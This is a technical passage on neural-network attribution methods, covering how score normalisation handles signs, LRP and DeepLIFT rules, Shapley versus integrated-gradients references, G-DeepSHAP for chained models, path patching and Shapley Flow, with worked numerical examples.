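Dividing by the total can hide signs as well. Attributions of (6, 3, 1) and (−6, −3, −1) have identical shares, though the output rose in the first case and fell in the second. LIG avoids this because its totals are distances, which are never negative. Other ways of normalising remove the signs of individual contributions. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) converts attributions to percentages that record a feature's importance but not its direction, which makes (6, −3, 1) the same as (6, 3, 1). *Bridging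 Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares attribution maps with gaze data, which has no negative values, so it keeps only the evidence in favour of the predicted class. A simple precaution is to compute the score both with and without signs, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) does for Spearman correlation.

### When the total is close to zero

Let $h = x_1 - x_2$, with input $(1, 0.9)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The inputs contribute 1 and −0.9, which nearly cancel and leave a total of 0.1. Dividing each contribution by this total gives shares of 10 and −9, which still sum to 1 but can't be read as fractions of a whole.

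If a second measurement puts the contribution of $x_2$ at −0.92, an error of 0.02, the total becomes 0.08 and the shares become 12.5 and −11.5. That small error produces an L2 distance of 3.5 between the two lists, more than twice the maximum for non-negative shares. The distance would be larger if the total were closer to zero, so L2 has no upper limit for signed shares. Contributions can also be negative in LIG, when a token moves the target vector back towards its starting value, and a few such cases could dominate an average.

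A small change does less harm at a hidden node than at the output. Let $y = h + x_3$ with $x_3 = 0.9$, so that $y$ rises from 0 to 1. The share of $x_1$ in $h$ is still 10, but the share of $h$ in $y$ is only 0.1, so their product is 1, which is correct. The large and small shares cancel as long as both runs are accurate and use the same change in $h$. When the total change at the output is small, there is no later share to cancel the large ones.

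Dividing instead by the sum of the absolute contributions keeps the distance between any two scaled lists to at most 2. In the first example that sum is 1.9, and the scaled attributions are 0.53 and −0.47. The faulty measurement gives 0.52 and −0.48, a distance of 0.008. Attributions scaled this way don't sum to 1 and don't compose along paths, so the analyst should chain the steps first and rescale only to compute the score.

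*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) divides each map by the root of its mean square, which is also safe unless every entry is zero. The mean squared difference between two such maps equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so it misses the same differences that the cosine misses. The paper also finds that the measure favours noisy methods in tests that scramble a model's weights and count a large change in the map as a good result, since noise adds to the change. In a path-consistency check, by contrast, noise makes a method look worse.

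### Averages, and something to compare them with

LIG's average weights every target token equally, so a 40-token sentence counts four times as much as a 10-token one. If credit spreads out more in longer sentences, the distances there are smaller and lower the average. Averaging within each sentence first, or grouping sentences by length, would separate the two effects.

Hwang and colleagues report the percentage of comparisons above a threshold, which shows how common large disagreements are. Reporting a similar percentage would help with maps of internal components, because an average over a dataset conceals variation between inputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found that the effect of a single connection in GPT-2 small varied strongly from one input to the next.

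The LIG averages also lack a random or uniform attribution for comparison. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) calibrated its similarity scores on 100 pairs of random maps and got averages between about 0.01 and 0.04, so a high score indicates similar maps. The L2 distance between share lists has no fixed chance level, so an analyst has to measure it on the same data.

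One baseline replaces the composed shares with equal shares, which for the first pair gives a distance of 0.36 from the end-to-end list. Another shuffles the composed shares among the tokens, which keeps them just as concentrated but destroys the match. Over all six orders of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the average distance is 0.39. The actual distance of 0.141 is well below both. With ITB, the shuffle should leave the target's own zero in place, since moving it would make the shuffled lists look worse than they are. A harder test uses the composed list of another target token in the same sentence, which would catch a method that favours the same few words everywhere.

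The score is 1 minus the ratio of the actual distance to the shuffled distance. It is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it is 0.64. Fleiss' kappa, which *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) uses to measure how far different models agree about important features, is also 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A distance of 0.214 would score 0.57 if shuffled shares in BERT averaged 0.50, but only 0.14 if they averaged 0.25.

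The analyst can also compare the consistency gap with the change in whole-layer shares after doubling the integration steps. If the shares at 32 and 64 steps differ by 0.05, the analyst can learn nothing about the split from a consistency gap of 0.05.

Repeat runs can agree and still be wrong. Hwang and colleagues made SHAP reruns much more alike by summarising the background data by cluster centres. But on the credit-scoring dataset, the top three features differed from those computed on the full background data by more than the threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons. This happened because summarising the background changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. Likewise, IG with a badly chosen baseline would give stable results however many steps the analyst used.

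## Methods that pass credit back layer by layer

A path-consistency check needs two measurements, but some attribution methods provide only one. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP start with the score at the output and pass it back one layer at a time until all of it reaches the inputs. An input's attribution is the sum of what arrives along its graph paths. These methods therefore compose by construction, so comparing them with themselves can't show whether the credit is right. Checking that requires an end-to-end calculation from outside the method.

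### Relevance and conservation

The credit in LRP goes by the name of relevance. In the basic rule, a neuron returns its relevance to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to neuron $j$. For each neuron $j$, the fractions sum to 1, so each layer receives the same total relevance as the layer above it had, a property called conservation.

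LRP is a family of methods, and most analysts use variants of the basic rule. The $z^+$-rule counts only positive contributions. The $\epsilon$-rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Suppose a neuron with relevance 8 received contributions of 3, 2 and −1. The table uses $\epsilon = 0.25$, the value that *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) uses for the last layers of its image classifiers.

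| Contribution | Basic rule | $z^+$-rule | $\epsilon$-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4.8 | 5.65 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.76 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | −1.88 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 7.53 |

The $\epsilon$-rule loses some relevance. The other two rules conserve it, but their relevance scores differ for every input, so we can't use conservation to determine which is right.

### DeepLIFT's multipliers

DeepLIFT compares each unit's value on the real input with its value on the baseline. Its basic quantity is the multiplier, the amount of credit an input receives per unit of its own change. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear function of one number, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in the function's output by the change in its input. Multipliers then combine across layers as gradients do:

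$$m_{x_i \to y} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to h_j}\, m_{h_j \to y}$$

The attribution of $x_i$ is its multiplier times its change from the baseline.

Let $h = x_1 + 2x_2$ and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The hidden value rises from 0 to 3 and the output from 0 to 2, so the multiplier from $h$ to $y$ is 2/3. The multipliers from the inputs to $h$ are 1 and 2. The attributions are therefore 2/3 for $x_1$ and 4/3 for $x_2$, which sum to the output change of 2.

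### Where the chain rule fails

DeepLIFT and LRP both chain discrete gradients, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule fails for these. For an input $g$, an intermediate value $h$ and an output $f$, their claim amounts to

$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta g} \neq \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h}\cdot\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta g}$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the change in a value from baseline to input. For single numbers, this is wrong. The change in $h$ cancels on the right, and the two sides are equal unless $h$ ends where it started, in which case the right side is undefined. Along a single chain of numbers, the rule holds for steps of any size.

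With several inputs, the objection is correct. In the example above, the multiplier of ⅔ describes what happens to $y$ when $h$ changes by 3, but $x_1$ on its own changes $h$ by only 1. These two changes in $h$ differ, so they don't cancel. If $x_1$ moves from 0 to 1 before $x_2$ moves, $h$ reaches only 1 and the output stays at 0. If $x_1$ moves after $x_2$, the output rises from 1 to 2. The direct effect of $x_1$ is therefore 0 or 1, depending on the order, and the product of the multipliers equals neither value.

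The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, settles the matter by averaging over all the orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[F\big(x_{S_\pi\cup\{i\}}\big) - F\big(x_{S_\pi}\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over every order $\pi$ in which the $n$ inputs can move from baseline to real value. $S_\pi$ is the set of inputs that move before input $i$, and $x_S$ has real values for the inputs in $S$ and baseline values for the rest. Shapley values are complete, like IG. In the example, $x_1$ gets the average of 0 and 1, which is ½, and $x_2$ gets the average of 1 and 2, which is 3/2.

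### IG and Shapley values can disagree about a split

Shapley values and IG are both reasonable end-to-end references, but checking the same chain against each can give opposite results. The table compares the ReLU example with the earlier quadratic one, which has $h = x_1 + x_2^2$, $y = h^2$ and the same input and baseline.

| Shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | ReLU example | Quadratic example |
|---|---|---|
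| Composed, either method | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| End-to-end IG | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.417, 0.583 |
| End-to-end Shapley | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 |

IG and Shapley values give the same composed shares here because they match on each module separately. In the ReLU example, the chain passes the check for IG and fails it for Shapley values. In the quadratic example, it is the other way round. The L2 distance between the mismatched shares is 0.118 in both cases.

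The two methods give different results because they evaluate the network at different points. A Shapley calculation uses only inputs that are fully on or fully off. At those points $x_2^2$ equals $x_2$, so the quadratic function is symmetric in the two inputs. IG evaluates the points in between, where $x_2^2$ is smaller than $x_1$. In the ReLU example, the inputs move together along IG's line and contribute to $h$ in a constant ratio of 1 to 2, so the position of the threshold doesn't affect their shares. It does affect the Shapley values, because $x_2$ can push $h$ past the threshold alone and $x_1$ can't.

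IG composes exactly if either module is linear. Shapley values compose exactly if the later module is linear, because the Shapley value of a weighted sum of functions is the weighted sum of their Shapley values. For Shapley values, a linear first module isn't enough, as the ReLU example shows, unless each hidden node depends on a single input and each input feeds a single node, because the nodes then switch on and off exactly as the inputs do.

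There is no neutral standard for choosing between the references. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input along the whole line. Shapley values give each input ½ because the output stays at zero until both have moved. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". DeepLIFT matches IG in the ReLU example and Shapley values in the quadratic one. The sensible reference is the quantity the layer-by-layer method is meant to approximate, and an analyst should choose it before looking at the gap.

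The main reason to accept an approximation is to save computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and no computer can go through every order of them. Sampling a few orders helps, but each one takes 10,000 runs of the network, while Sundararajan and colleagues usually need 20 to 300 for IG. They also suspect that mixtures of real and baseline pixels may look unlike anything in the training data and distort the result. DeepLIFT and LRP need little more than one pass back through the network.

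### Two networks that compute the same function

Implementation invariance is the name that Sundararajan and colleagues give to the requirement, mentioned earlier, that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. They show how DeepLIFT and LRP violate it with

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

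The networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 after the inner ReLU or inside it. This changes the intermediate values only when $x_1$ is below 1, and both outputs are then zero. So $f$ and $g$ are the same function.

Moving from a zero baseline to the input $(3, 1)$ raises both outputs from 0 to 1. In $f$, the value entering the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, so the outer multiplier is ½ and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule assigns 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$. In $g$, the value entering the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1, so the outer multiplier is 1. The inner ReLU turns a change of 3 in $x_1$ into a change of 2, so the rule assigns 2 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$.

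| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT on $f$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT on $g$ | 2 | −1 |
| End-to-end IG, either network | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| End-to-end Shapley, either network | 1.5 | −0.5 |

All the rows sum to 1. Only the comparison with an end-to-end method identifies the second row as the odd one out.

IG has the same problem when it is chained. If the analyst splits $g$ after the inner ReLUs, runs IG on each half and multiplies the results, the attribution is (2, −1), the same as DeepLIFT's. The same procedure on $f$ gives (1.5, −0.5). IG is implementation invariant on the undivided network, but chaining loses this property because the result then depends on the nodes at the split.

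LRP's attributions depend on how the rule treats the constant −1. If the rule divides all the relevance among the inputs, it produces the same two pairs as DeepLIFT. If the constant also receives a share, the attributions in both networks are 3 for $x_1$, −1 for $x_2$ and −1 for the constant. This version of the basic rule equals gradient times input in ReLU networks, so the rewrite doesn't affect it. It also fails where a function is flat, as the gradient does.

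### Moving the credit to pixels that don't matter

The credit a method gives to internal nodes can arguably depend on the implementation, because $f$ and $g$ have different internal nodes and someone tracing routes through a network wants to know about them. This defence doesn't apply to the total credit of an input. Rao and colleagues constructed a case in which LRP gives almost all the credit to pixels that can't influence the output.

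One test placed four images in a two-by-two grid and gave each quarter its own classification head, the final part of the network, which produces the class scores. Each head was connected only to its own quarter. Pixels in the other three quarters therefore have no effect on its score, so any credit they receive for that score is an error.

Next they inserted a linear layer in front of the head of VGG19, an image classifier. The new layer passes on the original signal unchanged and has two extra neurons. One sums all the activations from the disconnected quarters, and the other computes the negative of that sum. The next layer adds the two, which gives zero, so the network computes exactly the same function as before.

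Suppose the connected quarter contributes 4 to a neuron and the activations in the other quarters add up to 100. The neuron now receives 4, 100 and −100. The $z^+$-rule ignores the −100 and divides the relevance between the other two, so the connected quarter keeps only 4/104, or about 4%. The rest goes to pixels with no influence, while the total relevance stays the same. Rao and colleagues' attribution maps for VGG19 show this effect, with nearly all the credit moving to the disconnected quarters.

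End-to-end IG would give those pixels zero attribution, because the output's gradient with respect to them is zero everywhere. The basic LRP rule would also pass this test, because it would assign large positive relevance to one of the added neurons and equally large negative relevance to the other, and the two would cancel when passed back to the same pixels.

The construction proves that the problem can occur, but training is very unlikely to produce two neurons that cancel perfectly. A milder version arises in ordinary work with image classifiers, many of which contain batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by fixed amounts once training is over. An analyst can merge this step into the neighbouring layer or treat it as a separate layer. Both options give the same function, but Rao and colleagues, who chose to merge, note that LRP may distribute relevance differently. Anyone who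 reports LRP scores for such a network should say which option they used.

The $z^+$-rule also did better than any other method in one of Rao and colleagues' main tests. They used grids of four images from different classes, with an ordinary head that processes the whole grid, and measured how much of the positive credit for a class fell in the correct quarter. LRP scored well at the input, in the middle and at the last convolutional layer of both VGG19 and ResNet152. Most gradient-based methods, including IG, did poorly at the input.

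But this success depended heavily on a parameter, $\gamma$, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. Values up to 0.01 located the right image poorly, especially at the input. The commonly used value of 0.25 did well, as did the $z^+$-rule, which corresponds to an infinite $\gamma$. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the suppression of negative contributions, which they say preserves the signs assigned near the output, where most methods already locate the object well. If so, the maps look better partly because they leave out some of what the network computes, and a map that locates the right object can still give each input the wrong amount of credit.

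### From DeepLIFT to Shapley values

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) explains how DeepSHAP adapts DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values. For a nonlinear function of one hidden value, the Rescale rule credits that value with the whole change in output. This is its exact Shapley value because the function has no other input. The rule then divides this credit among the earlier inputs in proportion to their contributions, as though the function were linear. This step is an approximation, and it is why $x_1$ gets a share of 0.333 instead of 0.25 in the ReLU example.

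DeepLIFT has another rule, RevealCancel, that reduces the error. It puts the positive contributions to a hidden value in one group and the negative ones in another, computes exact Shapley values for the two groups, and then divides the credit proportionally within each group. On the network $g$ above, RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5), which agrees with both end-to-end references. It makes no difference in the ReLU example, where both contributions are positive and so are in the same group. Using more groups would bring the result closer to the Shapley value, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

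Chen and colleagues also compared the rules directly with exact Shapley values on the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + 100)$. They drew 100 random inputs with values between −1,000 and 1,000 and measured each rule's average absolute error. A modified RevealCancel rule was much more accurate than Rescale and somewhat more accurate than the original RevealCancel. This is the right kind of test for a method that composes by construction, because exact Shapley values don't depend on the layers. But the test covered only a single ReLU with four inputs, so errors couldn't build up over many layers.

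The original DeepSHAP used the average of a set of sample inputs as its baseline. The 2019 paper shows that getting Shapley values for the whole set requires computing a separate attribution against each sample and averaging the results. The two methods can give different answers when the model is nonlinear. For example, let $y = x^2$ with $x = 3$ and two baseline samples, 0 and 2. The separate attributions are 9 and 5, which average 7, while the average baseline of 1 gives an attribution of 8.

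Running each sample through the whole network also keeps the baselines of successive layers consistent, which averages taken layer by layer do not.

### Explaining a chain of models with different owners

In some applications, the modules belong to different organisations. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) describes a bank that judges loan applicants partly by a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. Explaining the bank's model alone would tell applicants that their credit score mattered, but not what determined it. An end-to-end method would need access to all three models, which the companies keep secret.

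Their method, G-DeepSHAP (generalised DeepSHAP), passes credit between the companies instead. The bank attributes its prediction to its own features and the two scores, then sends each company the credit for that company's score. The company divides the credit among its own features and sends the result back. If the credit score receives 0.4 and the applicant's missed payments account for 60% of the change in that score, the missed payments receive 0.24. The companies never exchange their models, but they must agree on a set of baseline applicants.

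For one baseline, the credit that input $i$ receives is

$$\psi_i = \sum_j \frac{\phi_{ij}}{\Delta h_j}\,\psi_j$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the amount that input $i$ contributed to $\Delta h_j$, the change in node $j$, and $\psi_j$ is the credit of node $j$. The fraction is the share $p_{ij}$ from the composed attribution at the start, so G-DeepSHAP is a composed attribution put forward as the final answer. Each company can use whatever method suits its model. Chen and colleagues use DeepLIFT for neural networks and TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for exact Shapley values, for models built from decision trees.

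Chen and colleagues prove that the credit at every stage sums to the change in the final output, provided that each company's method is complete. The proof also needs each method to give no credit to a node that hasn't changed. For such a node the formula would divide by zero, so G-DeepSHAP replaces the fraction with zero and drops any credit the node had. Shapley values and DeepLIFT meet this condition, but some complete methods don't. In the earlier network where $h_1$ rises and falls back, conductance gives −⅔ to $h_1$ and 5/3 to $h_2$. Dropping the −⅔ would leave the input with 5/3, although the output rose by only 1. Their remark that any complete method can be used is therefore slightly too broad.

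The result equals the exact Shapley values when every model in the series is linear, as Chen, Lundberg and Lee show in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), an earlier version of the paper. Otherwise it is an approximation, which they acknowledge is biased.

#### How the tests were done

For the loan example, Chen and colleagues used data on homeowners who had applied for credit secured on their homes. The fraud model was a set of decision trees with three features, and the credit model was a small neural network with nine. The bank's model, another set of trees, combined the two scores with the remaining features. It predicted repayment only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.681 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

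The comparison covered 1,000 applicants, each explained against 100 baseline applicants, and set G-DeepSHAP against three methods that treat the whole pipeline as a single black box. KernelSHAP and IME estimate Shapley values by random sampling, and LIME fits a simple model to the predictions near the input. The test replaced the five features with the most positive credit, or the five with the most negative, and measured how far the prediction moved. G-DeepSHAP was competitive with the best of the three on this test and did much better than LIME. It was also several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, and about ten times faster than LIME. Its explanations used features an applicant could understand, such as the age of their oldest credit account and the time since their last missed payment, instead of the opaque scores.

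A similar test used images of handwritten digits. A neural network turned each image into 100 features, and a tree model used these to identify zeros with 99.8% accuracy. The sampling methods used 100,000 samples each. Chen and colleagues removed the top 10% of pixels and repeated this for 20 random sets of five images. G-DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME, and was roughly ten times faster than the next fastest method.

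These results show that G-DeepSHAP finds important features quickly. A removal test depends only on which features rank highest, so it doesn't measure whether each feature gets the right amount of credit. In the ReLU example, the composed shares (0.333, 0.667) and the Shapley shares (0.25, 0.75) put the inputs in the same order, so they would get the same score on a removal test.

Chen and colleagues don't report how far G-DeepSHAP's attributions are from the Shapley values of the whole pipeline. The loan data have 22 features, so an exact calculation for one applicant and one baseline takes $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, runs of the pipeline. With small models, that is practical for at least a few applicants. It also requires access to all three models, which Chen and colleagues had because they trained them.

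The size of the error matters here because lending is a high-stakes decision. Chen and colleagues recommend their method for debugging models and finding scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest exact methods or models that people can interpret directly, but they argue that neither is feasible when the models are secret. An approximate explanation may well be better than none, but the applicant should still be told that it is approximate. A regulator with access to all the models could measure the error.

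### Passing components forward

*DePass* (2025) divides each hidden vector in a Transformer into components, for example one for each input token, and carries them forward through the layers. It keeps the attention weights and MLP activations fixed at their values on the real text, so the components can pass through each layer separately and still add up to the model's real hidden vector. RelP gets its exact sums in much the same way, but it passes credit backwards.

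Fixing the attention weights changes what the attribution measures. Suppose that $x_1$ sets an attention weight, $x_2$ sets the value that the weight multiplies, and the output is $x_1x_2$. At the input $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, IG and Shapley values both give each input ½. With the weight fixed at 1, $x_2$ gets all the credit. Similarly, a token that mattered only because it directed attention elsewhere would get no credit. The components still add up exactly, so a check on their sum would miss this omission, which a comparison with end-to-end IG or Shapley values would reveal.

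## Path effects measured by intervention

Besides calculating credit with gradients or propagation rules, an analyst can intervene in a network while it runs and measure how the output changes. In activation patching, the analyst runs a model on one text and replaces the value at an internal node with the value recorded on another text. This change can affect everything downstream of that node. Path patching changes only what passes along one path in the graph and measures the effect on the output.

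### How path patching works

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used path patching to study how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". The correct answer is the name that appears only once. The paper measures the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score for "Alice" minus its raw score for "Bob".

To measure the path from an attention head $h$ to a later node $r$, the analyst takes three steps:

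1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, with $h$ set to its value from the altered sentence and every other head held at its original value. Record the value that $r$ would take.
3. Run the original sentence once more with $r$ set to the recorded value, and see how far the logit difference moves.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route from $h$ to $r$ that passes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open because the MLPs and layer normalisation still respond to the change. The "path" from $h$ to $r$ therefore includes several routes, and an analyst who also froze the MLPs would measure the effect through fewer of them. When $r$ is the last vector before the output step, the result is the direct effect of $h$ on the answer.

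Path patching measures the effect of $h$ on the output through $r$ in one experiment, in which the last run passes the changed value of $r$ on to the output. This avoids multiplying the average effect of $h$ on $r$ by the average effect of $r$ on the output, the step that causes the consistency gap. However, every path needs its own runs, and a Transformer has a great many paths.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the method to any number of paths in any computational graph. An analyst who thinks a behaviour depends on five paths can replace the signal on all the others at once and see whether the behaviour persists.

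### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose that an input $x$ reaches the output $y$ directly and also through an intermediate node $m$. Let $Y(a, b)$ be the output when the direct path carries the signal from $x = a$ and the path through $m$ carries the signal from $x = b$. If $x$ goes from 0 to 1, its effects are

$$\text{total} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$$

$$\text{direct} = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$$

$$\text{indirect} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$$

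In ordinary use the two paths always carry the same signal, so $Y(1,0)$ and $Y(0,1)$ occur only when the analyst creates them by patching.

Let $m = 2x$ and $y = 3x + m$. The direct effect of $x$ on $y$ is 3, the indirect effect through $m$ is 2, and the total effect is 5. The path effects sum to the total in any linear system because each node's change is a weighted sum of the changes in the nodes that feed it. Substituting backwards to the input gives one term per path, which is the product of the weights along that path and the change in $x$. No term involves two paths, so changing the signal on one path doesn't alter what another contributes.

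### Two paths that interact

In a nonlinear system, the effect of one path can depend on what another path is carrying. Suppose two paths carry the same signal $x$, which changes from 0 to 1. An AND output is 1 only if both paths carry a 1, and an OR output is 1 if at least one does.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither path on | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one path on | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both paths on | 1 | 1 |
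| Sum of effects, switching each path on singly | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of effects, switching each path off singly | 2 | 0 |
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |

If two paths combine as an AND, switching on only one has no effect, but switching off either one in the full network turns the output off. If they combine as an OR, either path alone turns the output on, so removing just one from the full network changes nothing.

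None of these measurements is wrong. The difference between the sums and the total effect measures how strongly the paths interact:

$$I = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

If the total effect is $T$ and the interaction between the two paths is $I$, the effects of switching on each path alone sum to $T - I$, and the effects of switching off each path alone sum to $T + I$. The interaction is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. A consistency gap in a composed attribution can come from averaging the steps separately, but here each effect is measured exactly by one intervention. The sums differ from $T$ because the first omits the interaction and the second counts it twice.

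With two paths, averaging the effects of switching each path on and switching it off gives each path ½, and these sum to the total effect. This doesn't extend to three paths. For a three-way AND, the effects of switching on each path alone sum to 0, and the effects of switching off each path alone sum to 3. Their average is 1.5, but the total effect is 1. The Shapley value averages each path's effect over all the orders in which the paths can be switched on, which gives each path ⅓.

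*Interpretability in the Wild* starts from the intact sentence and corrupts one path, which corresponds to switching that path off. This would miss two redundant paths if the analyst tested them one at a time. Also restoring one path in a corrupted run would reveal them. With more than two paths, positive and negative interactions can cancel, so both sums can match the total even when the paths are not independent.

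The same distinction matters for approximations that take less compute. According to the overview *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the substitutions from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a product computes the AND of two paths, its gradient with both paths on is 1 for each path. Each estimate matches the effect of switching that path off, but they sum to 2 when the total effect is 1. EAP-IG averages the gradient between the altered and original inputs, which gives ½ for each path. These estimates sum to the correct total, but each is only half the effect of removing a path. The better method depends on whether the analyst wants to predict the effect of a removal or divide credit between the paths.

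### Credit on edges

Averaging over orders is straightforward for two separate paths. In a larger graph the paths share edges and nodes, so an analyst has to decide which orders make sense. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) does this by assigning credit to edges.

They treat an edge as a channel that carries its source's current value to its target. Until the channel delivers, the target goes on using the source's baseline value. All the nodes start at baseline, and the edges deliver one after another until every node has its real value. When a delivery reaches the output, every edge on the path it took gets credit for the change. For a path $p$, the credit is

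$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi}\Big[\nu(\text{paths up to and including } p) - \nu(\text{paths before } p)\Big]$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of permitted orders and $\nu$ is the output once the listed paths have delivered. An edge's credit is the sum over all the paths that contain it.

The running example predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, which both affect whether the pavement is wet. The prediction depends directly on only the sprinkler and the wetness. An ordinary Shapley calculation gives the season no credit, although a change of season would change the prediction. Other methods give the season all the credit, which hides that drying the pavement would also change the prediction.

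Wang and colleagues describe these as different choices of boundary. A boundary is a cut through the graph with the original inputs on one side and the output on the other. Everything on the output side counts as the model, and the edges that cross the cut are the model's inputs. Shapley Flow covers all boundaries at once. It applies three of the earlier requirements for attribution methods to edges: completeness at every boundary, zero credit for an edge that never changes the output, and the rule for weighted sums. It adds a fourth, boundary consistency, which requires an edge that crosses two boundaries to get the same credit at both. Without it, an analyst could change an input's credit just by adding more of the model's interior to the graph.

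### Why some orders have to go

Averaging over every possible order violates boundary consistency. Wang and colleagues prove this with an abstract game, but a committee vote on the same kind of graph is a clearer example.

Suppose a motion needs at least two of three votes to pass. Member $x_1$ casts one vote, along edge $a$. Member $x_2$ sends an instruction along edge $d$ to an office $B$, which casts the other two votes along edges $b$ and $c$. At baseline nobody votes for the motion, and in the real case everyone does.

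If the boundary lies before $B$, the office's two votes arrive together and make a majority, so edge $d$ gets credit of 1 and edge $a$ gets 0. If the boundary lies after $B$, the two votes can arrive separately, and $x_1$'s vote may come between them and decide the outcome. This happens in two of the eight possible orders (the instruction $d$ must come before $b$ and $c$). Averaging over all eight gives ⅜ each to $b$ and $c$ and raises the credit of $a$ from 0 to ¼, although nothing about the vote has changed.

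Shapley Flow restores consistency by allowing only depth-first orders. Once a node's value changes, the change must travel along all the node's outgoing edges and on to the output before anything else in the graph updates. The votes $b$ and $c$ therefore always arrive consecutively. Edge $a$ gets 0 wherever the boundary lies, $b$ and $c$ get ½ each, and $d$ gets 1. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) explains that the other edges go through the same updates whether the boundary lies before or after a node.

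Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only method that meets all four requirements. Their proof breaks any model into a weighted sum of simple games, each of which has value 1 once particular edges have delivered their values in a particular order. Only the last of these edges makes a difference in such a game, so it must get all the credit. An edge's credit in the full model must then be the weighted sum of its credits in these games.

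The proof does not separately require that interchangeable edges get equal credit, as the ordinary Shapley value does. Equal treatment comes from the general form of the completeness requirement, which averages over the permitted orders with equal weights. Weighting the orders differently would give another method, so the method is unique only given equal weights.

In Shapley Flow, the path credits from separate inputs sum exactly to the inputs' end-to-end Shapley values, just as path credits in joint flow sum to end-to-end IG values. This holds because the boundary can lie immediately after the inputs, where the depth-first orders are all the orders of the inputs. In the earlier example with $h = x_1 + 2x_2$ and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$, Shapley Flow gives shares of 0.25 and 0.75, whereas chaining Shapley values step by step gave 0.333 and 0.667.

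The main obstacle is the number of orders. Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 orders for each method they compared, on datasets with at most 18 features. A Transformer has far more paths than these datasets have features.

### Results on health data

One test used linear models, for which the correct effects are known. Wang and colleagues compared the attributions with these effects on 1,000 test examples per dataset. In a random graph of ten nodes, ordinary SHAP had no error on direct effects, but its average absolute error on indirect effects was 1.1. Shapley Flow had no error on either. (By "indirect" they mean the whole change in the output after an intervention on the variable, which is the total effect in the terms used above.)

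This confirms that the calculation works but provides little evidence about the choice of orders, because order makes no difference in a linear model. Wang and colleagues needed only one order to get the exact answer.

Wang and colleagues also trained a nonlinear model to predict survival from 18 measurements of 9,932 people in a health survey. For one person, ordinary SHAP gave age a credit of 0.10, while a method that traces credit to root causes gave it 0.16. According to the edge credits, the two values differed because age also affected the prediction through blood pressure. A third method, which fills in missing features from correlations, gave age −0.26, as though being older protected people. They drew the causal graph themselves and call it an oversimplification, so the example illustrates the method but does not establish anything about health. In a neural network, by contrast,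 the analyst knows the graph exactly.

### Inherited and added contributions

Janzing and colleagues instead measure how much of a node's influence the node added itself. Suppose a late train A delays train B, which then delays train C. If B only passes on the delay from A, its own contribution is zero, even though C would have been on time if B had been. Their measure, intrinsic causal contribution, treats what each node adds as a separate noise input and uses Shapley values to divide the uncertainty in the final outcome among these inputs.

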